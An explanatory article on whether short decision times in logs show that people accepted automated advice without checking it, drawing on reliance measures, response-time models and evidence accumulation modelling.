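# Decision time as a sign of reliance on automated advice

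## What is timed when a person accepts advice

In research on automated advice, decision time is the interval between when a recommendation appears and when the person settles on an answer. In many kinds of work, software now proposes a diagnosis, a risk rating or a forecast, and a person accepts or overrules it. It is hard to observe whether the person checked the proposal first, but a computer can easily log how long they took on every case, so researchers have looked for signs of checking in the logged time.

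In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. Each participant saw a table of a student's grades, credits and background, submitted a choice, then saw an AI's suggestion and submitted a final choice. It would be ordinary for a participant to pick "will finish", see that the AI agreed, and confirm three seconds later, since participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases.

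When a log shows that a person accepted advice in three seconds, they may not have checked it, or the case may have been easy. The researchers had hidden an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the option that went against both the data and the AI. Of those who saw it, 87% did not comply, perhaps because they did not check the explanation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* more generally attributes the acceptance of wrong advice to superficial engagement with the information on the screen. But the student in the hidden test was also the easiest case in the set. Every participant had already chosen correctly before the suggestion appeared, and the suggestion agreed with them, so they had little reason to read an argument for what they already believed.

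### Accepting, relying and checking

Reliance means letting the aid's advice determine or change one's decision. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Both definitions depend on whether the advice is correct because, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes, researchers have not agreed on a proper acceptance rate. Uncritical acceptance means accepting advice without checking it against the case, whether or not the advice is right. It concerns what the person did before answering, so it can't be detected by scoring the answer.

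| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision, with or without a check | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance, with or without a check | Correct decision, if the task has only two options |

If an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person accepts all 100 recommendations without looking at the cases, all 100 acceptances are uncritical. Yet 90 of them fall in the upper left cell and count as correct decisions, and only ten count as overreliance. A person may also examine a wrong recommendation at length and still accept it, which is overreliance despite checking.

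Whether the three-second confirmation counts as reliance at all depends on what the person thought beforehand. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level γ as a conditional probability:

γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H]

Here a is the final decision, y^AI the AI's recommendation and y^H the person's own prediction. If the AI and the person agree, γ is undefined, because one cannot tell from the final answer which of them the person followed. The participant who confirmed "will finish" therefore adds nothing to γ. Guo and colleagues also object to scoring reliance case by case. Following advice that is probably right is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong, so they call a person overreliant only if γ exceeds that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information.

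Most experiments keep the case-by-case score but differ in which cases they divide by. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) uses every case in which the AI's advice was wrong or second-best. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses only cases in which the advice was wrong and differed from the person's first answer. Suppose a person receives 20 wrong recommendations. Her first answer matches 8 of them, and she keeps it. On the other 12, she switches to the AI's answer 3 times. Her score is 11 out of 20, or 55%, if all the wrong advice counts, but 3 out of 12, or 25%, if only the disagreements count.

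People confirm a decision fastest when the advice matches what they already think. Spillner and colleagues found that the second decision took about half as long (54%) when the AI agreed with the first. A measure that covers only cases where the AI disagreed with the first decision therefore leaves out the acceptances that tend to be quickest.

### Where the clock starts and stops

With concurrent advice, the case and the recommendation appear together. A single interval, from when they appear to when the person submits a decision, covers the time spent on both. In an advice-after-judgment design, the person answers alone, then sees the advice and may revise. This gives two intervals, one from the appearance of the case to the first answer and one from the appearance of the advice to the final answer. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* lists two other arrangements, advice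 on demand and advice after a delay.

The procedure for giving advice affects people's behaviour as well as the measurement. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that alternatives to concurrent advice could reduce overreliance but made underreliance more likely, and did not change overall performance.

Times from the two procedures are hard to compare. Swaroop and colleagues had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. In their first experiment, participants without time pressure took 48 seconds per puzzle with concurrent advice and 65 seconds with advice after judgment. A smaller group with no aid took 63 seconds. Participants therefore probably spent most of the 65 seconds solving the puzzle, so the total is a poor measure of how long they considered the advice.

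Some experiments fall between the two. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had participants diagnose images of invented creatures without help, then diagnose the same images in a different order with an AI's recommendation beside each one. In pilot studies, people did not notice the repetition. This design records a first answer for every case, but the second-round time includes looking at the image again, while the second interval in Spillner's study does not necessarily include that. Participants were faster in the aided round, and practice could account for some of that.

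Studies start and stop the clock at different moments. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) stops it when the participant says the choice aloud. *Less or More* (2025), a study of recommendations on a simulated smartwatch, starts it only after the participant has watched a 30-second video of the situation, so participants do much of their examining of the case before timing begins.

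The meaning of a short second interval also depends on the length of the first. Someone who has spent forty seconds on a student's record has already examined it, so if the advice agrees with their judgment, two seconds is enough to notice that. Someone who answers after one second and confirms after two more has spent only three seconds on the whole case, and unless it was very easy, they hardly had time to check it at either stage. If a person abandons a forty-second judgment within two seconds of seeing the AI contradict it, they have had little chance to find a mistake in that judgment, though the advice may have pointed to something obvious.

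Spillner and colleagues report that, on average, each doubling of the first decision time went with a 26% longer second decision time. Their coefficient of 0.234 gives that figure only if they used base-2 logarithms for the first time. With natural logarithms, which they evidently used for the second, the increase is about 18%. They suggest that people who are unsure about a case take longer over both their first decision and the advice. It therefore makes more sense to compare the second decision time with the first for the same case than with a fixed number of seconds.

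### The parts of a latency

The recorded time from the appearance of the advice (or of the case, if they come together) to the final decision is the decision latency. One can write it as a sum:

decision latency = reading the advice + examining the case + comparing the two + pressing the button

Dividing the latency into parts is a way to account for the time, not a description of how people think, since they go back and forth between the parts and can skip some. Deliberation time is the time spent weighing the case and the advice, roughly the two middle parts, and nobody records it directly. Papers often use "deliberation" for the whole latency. For example, Johnson writes that higher stakes led to longer deliberation, but he measured the time taken per diagnosis.

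Reading time alone can account for large differences in decision time. *Less or More* found that adding an explanation to a recommendation lengthened the time to accept or dismiss it by about 1.9 to 4.6 seconds, depending on the format, with free text taking longest. Participants did not report more mental effort in deciding, but they reported less effort in reading the structured explanations than the free text, which suggests that much of the extra time went on reading. In Spillner's study, second decisions took 1.9 times as long with highlighted data as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. The researchers attribute much of this to the length and complexity of the formats. So someone who accepts a recommendation in six seconds when it comes with a paragraph of explanation may have deliberated less than someone who accepts one in three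 seconds with no explanation.

Pressing the button is usually the shortest part of the measured time, but the interface can make this part longer. One version of the smartwatch display hid some explanations behind a toggle, and 30 of the 44 participants complained of the extra effort.

Aid latency, the time the aid takes or appears to take to produce its advice, is not one of these parts. The models behind the smartwatch recommendations would have taken tens of seconds to respond, which is partly why the researchers simulated the interface. In a live system, timing from the user's request adds this wait to the user's own time. Logging both the request and the moment the advice finishes appearing makes it possible to separate the wait from the user's time. The wait may also change how people regard the advice.

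### Recording and cleaning the times

Most latencies are short and a few are very long, because a response time can't fall below zero but can run to several minutes. In Spillner's study, the final decisions had a mean time of 13.2 seconds and a median of 5.9. A few long times can produce this kind of gap. For example, if nine people take 5 seconds and a tenth takes 95, the mean is 14 seconds, though nobody's time was close to that. The median is 5 seconds, and averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 6.7.

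Taking logarithms also compares times by ratio, so going from 2 seconds to 4 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. This suits decision times because a second matters more in a quick decision than in a slow one, and it is why Spillner's effects are expressed as multiples. Medians are simpler and describe the typical response well enough, but they don't describe the slowest responses, which may include some of the real checking. For one of his analyses, Johnson standardised the times by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts effects on a common scale but doesn't change the skew.

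Some long decision times include time spent away from the task. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) timed online labelling decisions from one submission to the next, and found that a few participants had disconnected midway, done other things and come back, which produced some very long times. An upper cut-off removes the most extreme of these. Logging when the browser tab is in the background would catch more of these breaks, but not those where a participant leaves the tab open and looks at a phone.

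Very fast responses call for more care. Swaroop and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than three seconds on at least three questions, along with anyone who took much longer over one question than over the rest. These rules removed 4 people from the first experiment and 12 from the second. The lower limit is reasonable for puzzles that take most people nearly a minute, since three seconds is hardly enough to read the rules. On the student task, it would have excluded ordinary behaviour. Spillner and colleagues looked for a distinct group of suspiciously quick responses and found none. Final decisions made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than twenty seconds.

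They conclude that the quick participants were taking the task seriously. The 75.1% score is weak evidence for this, because the AI was right in 73% of cases and anyone who copied it would have scored about as well. The first choices are better evidence, because participants had no advice to copy when they made them. Those who chose in under two seconds were right 65.4% of the time, about as often as those who took longer.

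In a study of uncritical acceptance, setting a minimum decision time also excludes some of the most likely instances from the analysis. It seems better to keep them, report the results with and without them, and base any minimum on how long the task takes to read.

People also keep thinking about a case after submitting their answer. If time is measured from one submission to the next, that thinking is counted toward the next case. A "next case" button that starts the timer would fix this. A similar problem, with no obvious fix, arises when people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterward. Doubts about the first answer lengthen the second interval and look like attention to the advice.

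Showing participants a timer also changes how long they take. In some blocks of their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues put a 60-second countdown beside each puzzle, with 20 seconds for revising after advice. Missing the limit had no direct consequence, yet average times fell from 48 to 39 seconds when advice appeared with the puzzle and from 65 to 56 seconds when it came after an initial judgment. Participants who had worked under the timer stayed quick after it disappeared, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which each person worked either with a timer throughout or without one.

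### Time in reviews of reliance measures

Current reviews barely cover time. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice. Sixteen reported accuracy and 13 reported overreliance. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the AI's, and eight reported the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer. Neither their inventory of measures nor their list of definitions includes response time. In surveying the subject, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* mentions time pressure and speed of interaction as influences on reliance, not as signs of it.

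The omission is a little odd because Raees and Papangelis themselves complain that studies barely measure how people engage with features meant to make them think. Twenty of the 22 experiments they cover let people answer before seeing the advice, at least in part. This design makes it possible to time the response to advice separately from the first look at the case. The 22 include experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, who report response time as one of three main outcomes.

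## Why a short time does not by itself show uncritical acceptance

The argument from a fast acceptance to an unchecked one has two premises and a conclusion:

- Checking a recommendation takes time.
- This person accepted the recommendation quickly.
- So this person did not check it.

A short decision time shows that someone accepted advice without checking it only if a check would have taken that person longer than the logged time in that case. If a check takes two seconds, someone who accepts the advice after three seconds could have checked it. The log doesn't record how long a check would have taken.

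### How long a check takes

Suppose software compares invoices with orders and a clerk confirms each match. If the invoice and the order each have one line for £40, she can check the match about as fast as she can read the two numbers. An invoice with twelve lines and a discount might take her a minute. Three seconds would be enough to check the first invoice but probably not the second, though both confirmations would look the same in the log.

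As in the student task, people who have already judged a case can quickly confirm advice that agrees with them. Even without advice, people take less time to confirm their own earlier answers than to change them. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* reports an experiment in which participants gave a first answer and could then rethink it. They spent an average of 11.4 seconds rethinking when they kept the answer and 20.1 seconds when they changed it. They also spent less time rethinking when the first answer had felt right. That feeling can be mistaken, so a quick confirmation shows that the person was probably confident, but not whether the confidence was justified.

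Expertise can shorten the time needed to check advice. In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, van der Linden (2009) describes test takers as trading speed against accuracy, with more able people able to reach the same accuracy at a higher speed. But able people don't always work faster. Across five tests of ability or knowledge that he reviews, the correlation between speed and ability ranged from −0.65 to 0.30. He suspects that able people manage their time better, speeding up when the limit is tight and slowing down when it isn't. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* reports that people with higher intelligence scores were faster only on simple tests and took longer on hard problems. If experts reviewing advice behave the same way, a fast acceptance is unremarkable on a routine case and slightly more suspicious on a hard one.

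Practice speeds people up too. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, treat it as well established that people answer faster as a session goes on, and they left one data set out of several analyses for this reason. A person's hundredth acceptance of the day may therefore be quicker than the tenth even if they check both equally well. But people would also get faster if they were gradually giving up on checking.

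People who worry about fast acceptances usually have low motivation in mind, and when that is the cause, they are right to conclude that the acceptance was uncritical. But unmotivated people aren't always fast. As van der Linden points out, someone who isn't trying can perform anywhere below their speed-accuracy curve, which includes being both slow and inaccurate. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) studied the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each invite an intuitive wrong answer. Among 391 people, response time correlated only weakly with accuracy, although a popular explanation of the errors is that people are unwilling to put in the time.

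### Inferring a process from a time

Researchers call this kind of step a reverse inference. It goes from an observed sign back to a process known to produce that sign, and it goes wrong when other processes produce the same sign. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes a standard example from brain imaging. Many papers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as evidence of mental conflict, until researchers found that effort without conflict activates the same region.

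Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, criticised studies that found people make one kind of choice faster than another and concluded that the faster kind is intuitive. People choose quickly when they like one option much more than the other, and slowly when they like both about equally. They imagine two experimenters who each offer people a series of choices between an ale and a bourbon. If one stocks good ales and poor bourbons, and the other does the reverse, ale choices will be faster in the first experiment and bourbon choices in the second. The experimenters would then draw opposite conclusions about which drink people intuitively favour, although the difference in speed came from the particular drinks they stocked.

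The same thing happened with real data. In one experiment, 25 people chose 70 times between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but this difference doesn't by itself show that selfishness is intuitive. The options led people to choose selfishly 64% of the time, and once Krajbich and colleagues accounted for how strongly each person preferred the option they chose, they found no difference in speed between the two kinds of choice.

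Changing the payoffs also reversed the pattern, so fast people could look either selfish or generous. In a second experiment, 175 people decided how much of a sum to put into a common pot, which paid every member of a group of four a fixed return on each unit contributed. When the return was 0.3 units, the faster half of the participants contributed 14% of their money and the slower half 38%. When it was 0.9, the faster half contributed 70% and the slower half 58%.

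Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, reached a similar view through seven studies. Very selfish and very cooperative decisions were both fast, and intermediate ones were slow. The researchers attribute this to people taking longer when they feel conflicted. Pushing participants to rely on intuition increased cooperation but didn't change how conflicted they felt. Rand's involvement gives the paper some weight here, because he had co-written the best-known study to argue from response times that cooperation is intuitive.

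*Cooperation and decision time* (Evans and Rand, 2018), a later review, distinguishes the effect of time pressure from the meaning of a decision time people choose for themselves. Time pressure seems to make people rely more on intuition, but a person who decides quickly without it often just has a clear preference. So even if people accept more wrong recommendations when an experimenter rushes them, it doesn't follow that people who accept advice quickly of their own accord have skipped checking it.

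People tend to decide faster when the evidence is clear. If an aid is right in nine cases out of ten, most cases will clearly favour acceptance, so acceptances will tend to be faster than rejections even for someone who checks every case. With an aid that is usually and obviously wrong, rejections would tend to be faster. The gap between a person's average acceptance and rejection times is therefore a poor measure of checking, unless the evidence was equally clear in the cases being compared.

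Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in a commentary on *Rethinking fast and slow*, think the criticism applies less widely than it appears to. They agree that it is a fallacy to label a response intuitive because it was fast. But they argue that response times can still reveal how people reached an answer if an experimenter changes one feature of a problem and holds the rest fixed. Their main example is a puzzle in which Paul belongs to a group made up almost entirely of nurses, but his description sounds more like a doctor. Most people go with the description, but they take roughly five seconds longer when the numbers contradict the description than when they support it. This suggests that many of them noticed the contradiction and went with the description anyway.

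When the numbers are less lopsided, such as 700 to 300 instead of 995 to 5, the slowdown shrinks for people who go with the description but not for those who go with the numbers. Pennycook and colleagues take this to mean that more people in the first group now miss the contradiction. They think models based only on how close the options are could explain some of this, but less easily.

This suggests that studies of advice could make better use of decision times by giving people matched recommendations, some that the case supports and some that it contradicts. If a person accepts both kinds equally fast, they probably aren't noticing the contradictions. Such a test needs several decisions from each person. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016), in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, explain that when everyone answers a question only once, comparing fast answers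 with slow ones also means comparing different people, who may differ in many ways.

### What the time does tell

Response times can still be informative. Konovalov and Krajbich imagine two people, Anne and Bob, who each choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. Both take the $40, Anne after 5 seconds and Bob after 10. They look equally patient from their choices alone, but Anne is probably more patient, because her faster decision suggests that she found the $40 more attractive.

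Decision times also reflected the strength of people's preferences in real choices. In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept the same coin toss, which would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Forty-four declined, and the faster ones tended to be more averse to losses, as measured from all 30 of their choices (a rank correlation of 0.43). Slow choices were also less stable. When people faced the same gambles a second time, the choices they reversed had taken 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.40 seconds for those they repeated.

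Konovalov and Krajbich caution that the difference between Anne's and Bob's times might mislead us about their patience if Anne follows a rule of thumb while Bob deliberates, or if Anne is simply younger or smarter. For preferences over money, it may be reasonable to assume that people decide in roughly the same way. When people receive advice, one may check it and another may not, and that difference is what the analyst wants to detect. An analyst who assumes a common strategy can use decision times to tell how clear the case seemed to each person, but has already assumed that people do not differ in whether they check.

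In their data, long decision times occur almost only when a person is close to indifferent, while short times can occur at any strength of preference. Evidence accumulation models predict this pattern. A long pause before accepting advice is therefore fairly good evidence that the person was torn, at least for the simple choices of one to three seconds that they mostly studied, but a short pause is weak evidence of how strongly the person preferred to accept it.

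### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much a fast acceptance should change one's mind. Suppose that people accept one recommendation in five without checking it, on easy and hard cases alike. Of these unchecked acceptances, 80% are fast. When people do check, 50% of their acceptances are fast on easy cases and 10% on hard ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a fast acceptance is unchecked:

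P(unchecked | fast) = P(fast | unchecked) × P(unchecked) ÷ P(fast)

On easy cases, the probability that a quick acceptance was uncritical is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 29%. On hard cases, the 0.5 becomes 0.1, and the probability is 67%. If 70% of cases are easy, 1,000 acceptances break down as follows.

| Cases | Fast, unchecked | Fast, checked | Share of fast acceptances that are unchecked |
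|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (700) | 112 | 280 | 29% |
| Hard (300) | 48 | 24 | 67% |
| All (1,000) | 160 | 304 | 34% |

Without knowing the decision time, one would put the chance that an acceptance was unchecked at 20%. A fast time raises that chance to 34% if one knows nothing about the case, so about two in three fast acceptances are still checked. This 34% is close to the figure for easy cases because most fast acceptances come from easy cases.

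How strongly a fast acceptance suggests a skipped check depends on how much more often unchecked acceptances are fast than checked ones. On easy cases they are 1.6 times as likely to be fast, which is weak evidence. On hard cases they are eight times as likely, which is fairly strong evidence. It also matters how often people skip the check overall. If they skipped it half the time, the chance that a fast acceptance was unchecked would be 62% on easy cases and 89% on hard ones. If they skipped it one time in twenty, the chances would be 8% and 30%, so even on a hard case a fast acceptance would more likely have been checked. In practice nobody knows the overall rate, and it is usually what the person reading the log is trying to estimate.

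### Short for this person on this case

It would be better to compare each decision time with the time expected from that person on that case. Educational testing has had a way to do this for years. In the example van der Linden uses to introduce it, one student adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds, and another adds the same two numbers plus 58 and 79 in 13 seconds. The second student took longer but may well have been working faster, because there was more to add.

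He therefore defines speed as the amount of labour an item requires divided by the time taken, much as a physicist divides distance by time. Turning this around, time is labour divided by speed. Taking logarithms changes the division into a subtraction, and a random error allows for the fact that nobody takes exactly the same time twice:

ln T = β − τ + ε

T is the time taken, β is the item's time demand, τ is the person's speed and ε is an error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The model is called lognormal because the logarithm of T is normally distributed. Van der Linden first proposed it in *A lognormal model for response times on test items* as a flexible way to fit skewed times, and later derived it from the definition of speed.

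The useful quantity here is the residual, ln T − (β − τ). Suppose a typical reviewer takes 20 seconds on a long case and 5 on a short one, and Maria works twice as fast. Her expected times are then about 10 seconds and 2.5 seconds. She accepts the advice on both cases in 3 seconds. On the short case her residual is ln(3 ÷ 2.5), or 0.18, so she was slightly slow by her own standards. On the long case it is ln(3 ÷ 10), or −1.20. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, a time that short should occur less than once in a hundred such cases.

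A task can take longer without being more difficult. A long sum takes more time than a short one, but anyone who can do the short one can do both. Van der Linden reports that the difficulty of questions and the time they required were correlated at 0.65 on an arithmetic test for military applicants, 0.30 on an accountancy exam and −0.33 on the quantitative part of a business school admissions test. An analyst who adjusts decision times for difficulty alone will therefore often adjust them badly.

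Ignoring differences between the items altogether is worse. Van der Linden compared two students, picked arbitrarily from a large data set, who had answered the same 15 questions. Their response times had a correlation of 0.89, and each student's correct answers correlated with the other's times (0.27 and 0.21). Neither student could have affected the other, so these correlations came from the questions alone. Similarly, someone who pools acceptances across many cases could find that fast ones are more often right, or more often wrong, only because of which cases people tend to answer quickly.

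The model has a serious weakness as a detector of uncritical acceptance because it compares people with themselves. If Maria never checks anything, her estimated working speed will be very high and her residuals will be close to zero, just as they would be for an expert who checks everything quickly. Likewise, if most reviewers accept a certain case without checking it, the estimated time demand for that case will be low. One remedy would be to estimate time demands from sessions in which people definitely check, for example because they have to write down the evidence for each decision.

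The basic model also assumes that people work at a constant speed. This assumption held well in the accountancy exam, where candidates were at most 1.3 seconds slower than expected near the start, on questions that took nearly a minute each. The assumption seems less safe for someone who reviews the same kind of case for months. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* describes software that lets speed change from item to item, but a change in speed could again come from practice or carelessness.

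### Less time than it takes to read

A large negative residual shows that a response was unusually fast, but not why. Van der Linden and Guo, in *Bayesian Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive Testing*, use the lognormal model to find suspicious response times on exams. Marianti, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Testing for aberrant behavior in response time modeling*, list prior knowledge of the questions and rapid guessing as possible causes of such times. Rapid guessing at the end of a timed test often means that the person has run out of time. Someone who has seen a question before answers fast and correctly, and Qian et al. (2016) used a response-time model to look for such people in two professional licensing exams.

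Rapid guessing is still the best case for a fixed time threshold. If nobody could read a question in less than ten seconds, a test taker who answers after two didn't work out the answer from the question. The argument at the start of the section becomes valid here because the check has a known minimum length and the recorded time is below it. There is also no need to estimate how fast this person usually works.

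Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether to accept a recommendation based on a 300-word report. Even at ten words a second, much faster than most people can read with understanding, the report takes 30 seconds to read. A reviewer who accepts after four seconds hasn't read the whole report in that time. But they may still have reviewed the case if they had seen the report earlier, or if a single line or figure in it settles the matter. For example, a reviewer who knows that the decision depends on one date in the top corner can check that date in four seconds.

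A decision time above the minimum needed to read the report proves little about whether the reviewer read it. A reviewer who takes 45 seconds had time to read the report, but may have spent it on the explanation of the advice or on a phone call. Taking less time than other reviewers doesn't show uncritical acceptance either. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* cites a warning from Myrseth and Wollbrant that the faster responses in an experiment may still be slow enough for deliberate thought. If most reviewers take two minutes over the report and one takes 50 seconds, the faster reviewer could still have read every word.

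Comparing decision time with the minimum time needed to read the case is useful for long documents but nearly useless for short ones. When the case is a single image or a line of figures, that minimum may be a second or less, and people will rarely accept advice faster than that.

### When it makes sense not to check

Even proof that a person hadn't checked wouldn't show that they had made a mistake. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat checking as something people do when the benefits outweigh the effort. They asked online workers to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI that proposed an answer, and varied the difficulty of the maze and the kind of explanation the AI gave.

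Turn-by-turn directions didn't reduce overreliance on the AI in any of the mazes, because following them took as much work as solving the maze. Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance when the path visibly ran through a wall, especially in the hardest mazes, where the highlight saved the most effort. Paying a bonus for correct answers also reduced it. These results fit the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, although measuring overreliance doesn't directly show who checked the AI's answer.

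One can write the trade-off as a simple inequality. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss from an error that nobody catches and c the cost of checking. Say the aid is wrong in 2% of cases, a check catches half of its errors and each uncaught error costs £50. Then a check is worth 50p on average. If it takes two minutes of someone's time at £30 an hour, it costs £1, and skipping it is sensible. If the aid is wrong in 10% of cases, the check is worth £2.50 and skipping it is a mistake. The log could show the same three seconds either way.

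This also casts doubt on the worked example's assumption that people skip checks equally often on easy and hard cases. Checks on hard cases take more effort, so people might skip more of them. If they skipped 30% on hard cases and 15% on easy ones, the probability that a fast acceptance was unchecked would be 77% on hard cases and 22% on easy ones. But aids may also make more mistakes on hard cases, which makes checking those more worthwhile. If people realise this, they may not skip more checks on hard cases.

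Whether checking is worth the effort depends on whose interests are counted. The reviewer does the checking, but a patient or customer often bears the loss from an error. A reviewer who has learned that the aid is nearly always right may be acting sensibly from her own point of view when she stops checking. But if her employer has told customers that a person reviews every decision, they aren't getting the review they were told about, even when the aid is right.

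## Models fitted to choices and times together

People may accept advice quickly for several reasons, so decision times alone can't show whether anyone checked it. Researchers therefore fit evidence accumulation models to people's answers, their errors and the full spread of their times, and estimate how much evidence each person required and how quickly it built up. They hope these data will distinguish a careless person from a person with an easy case, even if both took the same time.

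### How the race works

One version that is simple enough to work through by hand is the linear ballistic accumulator, which Brown and Heathcote introduced in 2008. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, describe it as a race between the possible answers. Each answer has an accumulator, which is a running total of the support for it. Someone who must accept or reject a recommendation has two accumulators, and each decision runs as follows:

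1. Each total starts at a random point between zero and some upper limit.
2. Each total rises in a straight line. The rate varies from one decision to the next around an average, which is normally higher for the answer that the case supports.
3. The first total to reach its threshold determines the answer.

The formula for the decision time is

time = (threshold − start point) ÷ rate + non-decision time

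Non-decision time covers taking in the display and pressing the key. The rest of the response time is the model's counterpart to deliberation time. It is an estimate, because nobody can observe a rate or a threshold.

Suppose a person's threshold for accepting is 1.0, and the total starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.4 per second. The total must rise by 0.8 to reach the threshold, which takes 2 seconds. With 0.3 seconds of non-decision time, she accepts after 2.3 seconds.

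### One time with three causes

Now suppose she accepts after 1.9 seconds instead. Any of these changes would account for it:

- The case is easier, so the rate is 0.5: (1.0 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.9.
- The case is the same, but the advice adds 0.1 to the rate: (1.0 − 0.2) ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) + 0.3 = 1.9.
- She lowers her threshold to 0.84: (0.84 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.9.

Lowering the threshold is the closest of these to carelessness, because she settles for less evidence. On the easier case, she required as much evidence as before but got it sooner. If the advice raised the rate, she also required as much evidence as before, but a fifth of it came from the aid rather than the case.

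A higher start point would have the same effect as a lower threshold, because only the distance between the two matters for a single accumulator. If she expected the aid to be right and started at 0.36, she would again have 0.64 to climb and would accept after 1.9 seconds.

Errors help separate these causes. Suppose accepting is correct, but on this occasion the total for the wrong answer starts high, at 0.55, and rises by 0.2 per second. The table shows when each total would produce an answer.

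| Change | Correct answer ready | Wrong answer ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 s | 2.55 s | Correct |
| Easier case | 1.90 s | 2.55 s | Correct |
| Right advice adds 0.1 to the correct answer's rate | 1.90 s | 2.55 s | Correct |
| Wrong advice adds 0.1 to the wrong answer's rate | 2.30 s | 1.80 s | Wrong |
| Both thresholds fall to 0.84 | 1.90 s | 1.75 s | Wrong |

A lower threshold gives chance early in a decision more influence on the choice, so over many decisions it produces more errors whether the advice is right or wrong. Advice that adds to the rate produces fewer errors when it is right and more when it is wrong. The table's rows for an easier case and for right advice are identical, so the only way to tell them apart is to see how the same person does on equally hard cases without advice.

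The spread of the times provides further evidence. Suppose the rate is 0.2 on a slow decision, 0.4 on a typical one and 0.6 on a fast one.

| Rate | Original time | With 0.1 added to the rate | With the threshold at 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.30 s | 2.97 s | 3.50 s |
| 0.4 | 2.30 s | 1.90 s | 1.90 s |
| 0.6 | 1.63 s | 1.44 s | 1.37 s |

The typical time falls to 1.9 seconds either way, but the higher rate shortens the slow decision more and the fast one less. An average would obscure this difference. The table also shows that recorded times have a long tail because equal steps up and down in the rate change the time by unequal amounts.

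Researchers have also tested whether the parameters change in experiments as their names suggest. According to Strickland and colleagues, telling people to be accurate instead of fast tends to raise thresholds, making stimuli easier to tell apart raises the rate toward the correct answer, and requiring a more elaborate response lengthens non-decision time. But few experimental changes affect only one parameter.

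### Advice in an air traffic task

In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* (2021), Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues applied the model to people working with an automated aid. On each trial, participants saw two aircraft flying toward an intersection and had eight seconds to decide whether the aircraft would come within five nautical miles of each other, which counted as a conflict. The 24 participants, mostly students, each made 2,400 decisions over two days. On half the trials, an aid displayed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" beside the aircraft, and on the other half a row of hash signs appeared there instead.

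The aid was right on 90% of trials, about as often as the researchers expected people to be right without it. They matched trials with and without the aid on speed and distance, which lets us separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case. The table shows average times for correct answers.

| | Accuracy with aid | Accuracy without aid | Time with aid | Time without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
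| Aid right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

On average, participants accepted correct advice no faster than they reached the same answer alone, but took almost half a second longer to reject wrong advice. These averages exclude the 27% of wrong recommendations that participants accepted. Participants who gained the most accuracy from correct advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79).

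Strickland and colleagues considered two ways in which advice could affect the race. Advice could raise the rate for the answer the aid recommends (excitation) or lower the rate for the other answer (inhibition). They compared the rates with those on the paired unaided trials and found strong inhibition but only weak excitation. Thresholds hardly changed.

The earlier numbers show how inhibition produces this pattern. Suppose the aircraft are in conflict, and without advice the rate is 0.4 for "conflict" and 0.2 for "non-conflict". If the aid correctly recommends "conflict", inhibition lowers the rate for "non-conflict" by 0.1 and the rate for "conflict" stays at 0.4. The person answers after 2.3 seconds, as she would alone, but "non-conflict" is less likely to win. If the aid wrongly recommends "non-conflict", the rate for "conflict" falls to 0.3, so the correct answer takes almost 3 seconds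 and loses the race more often.

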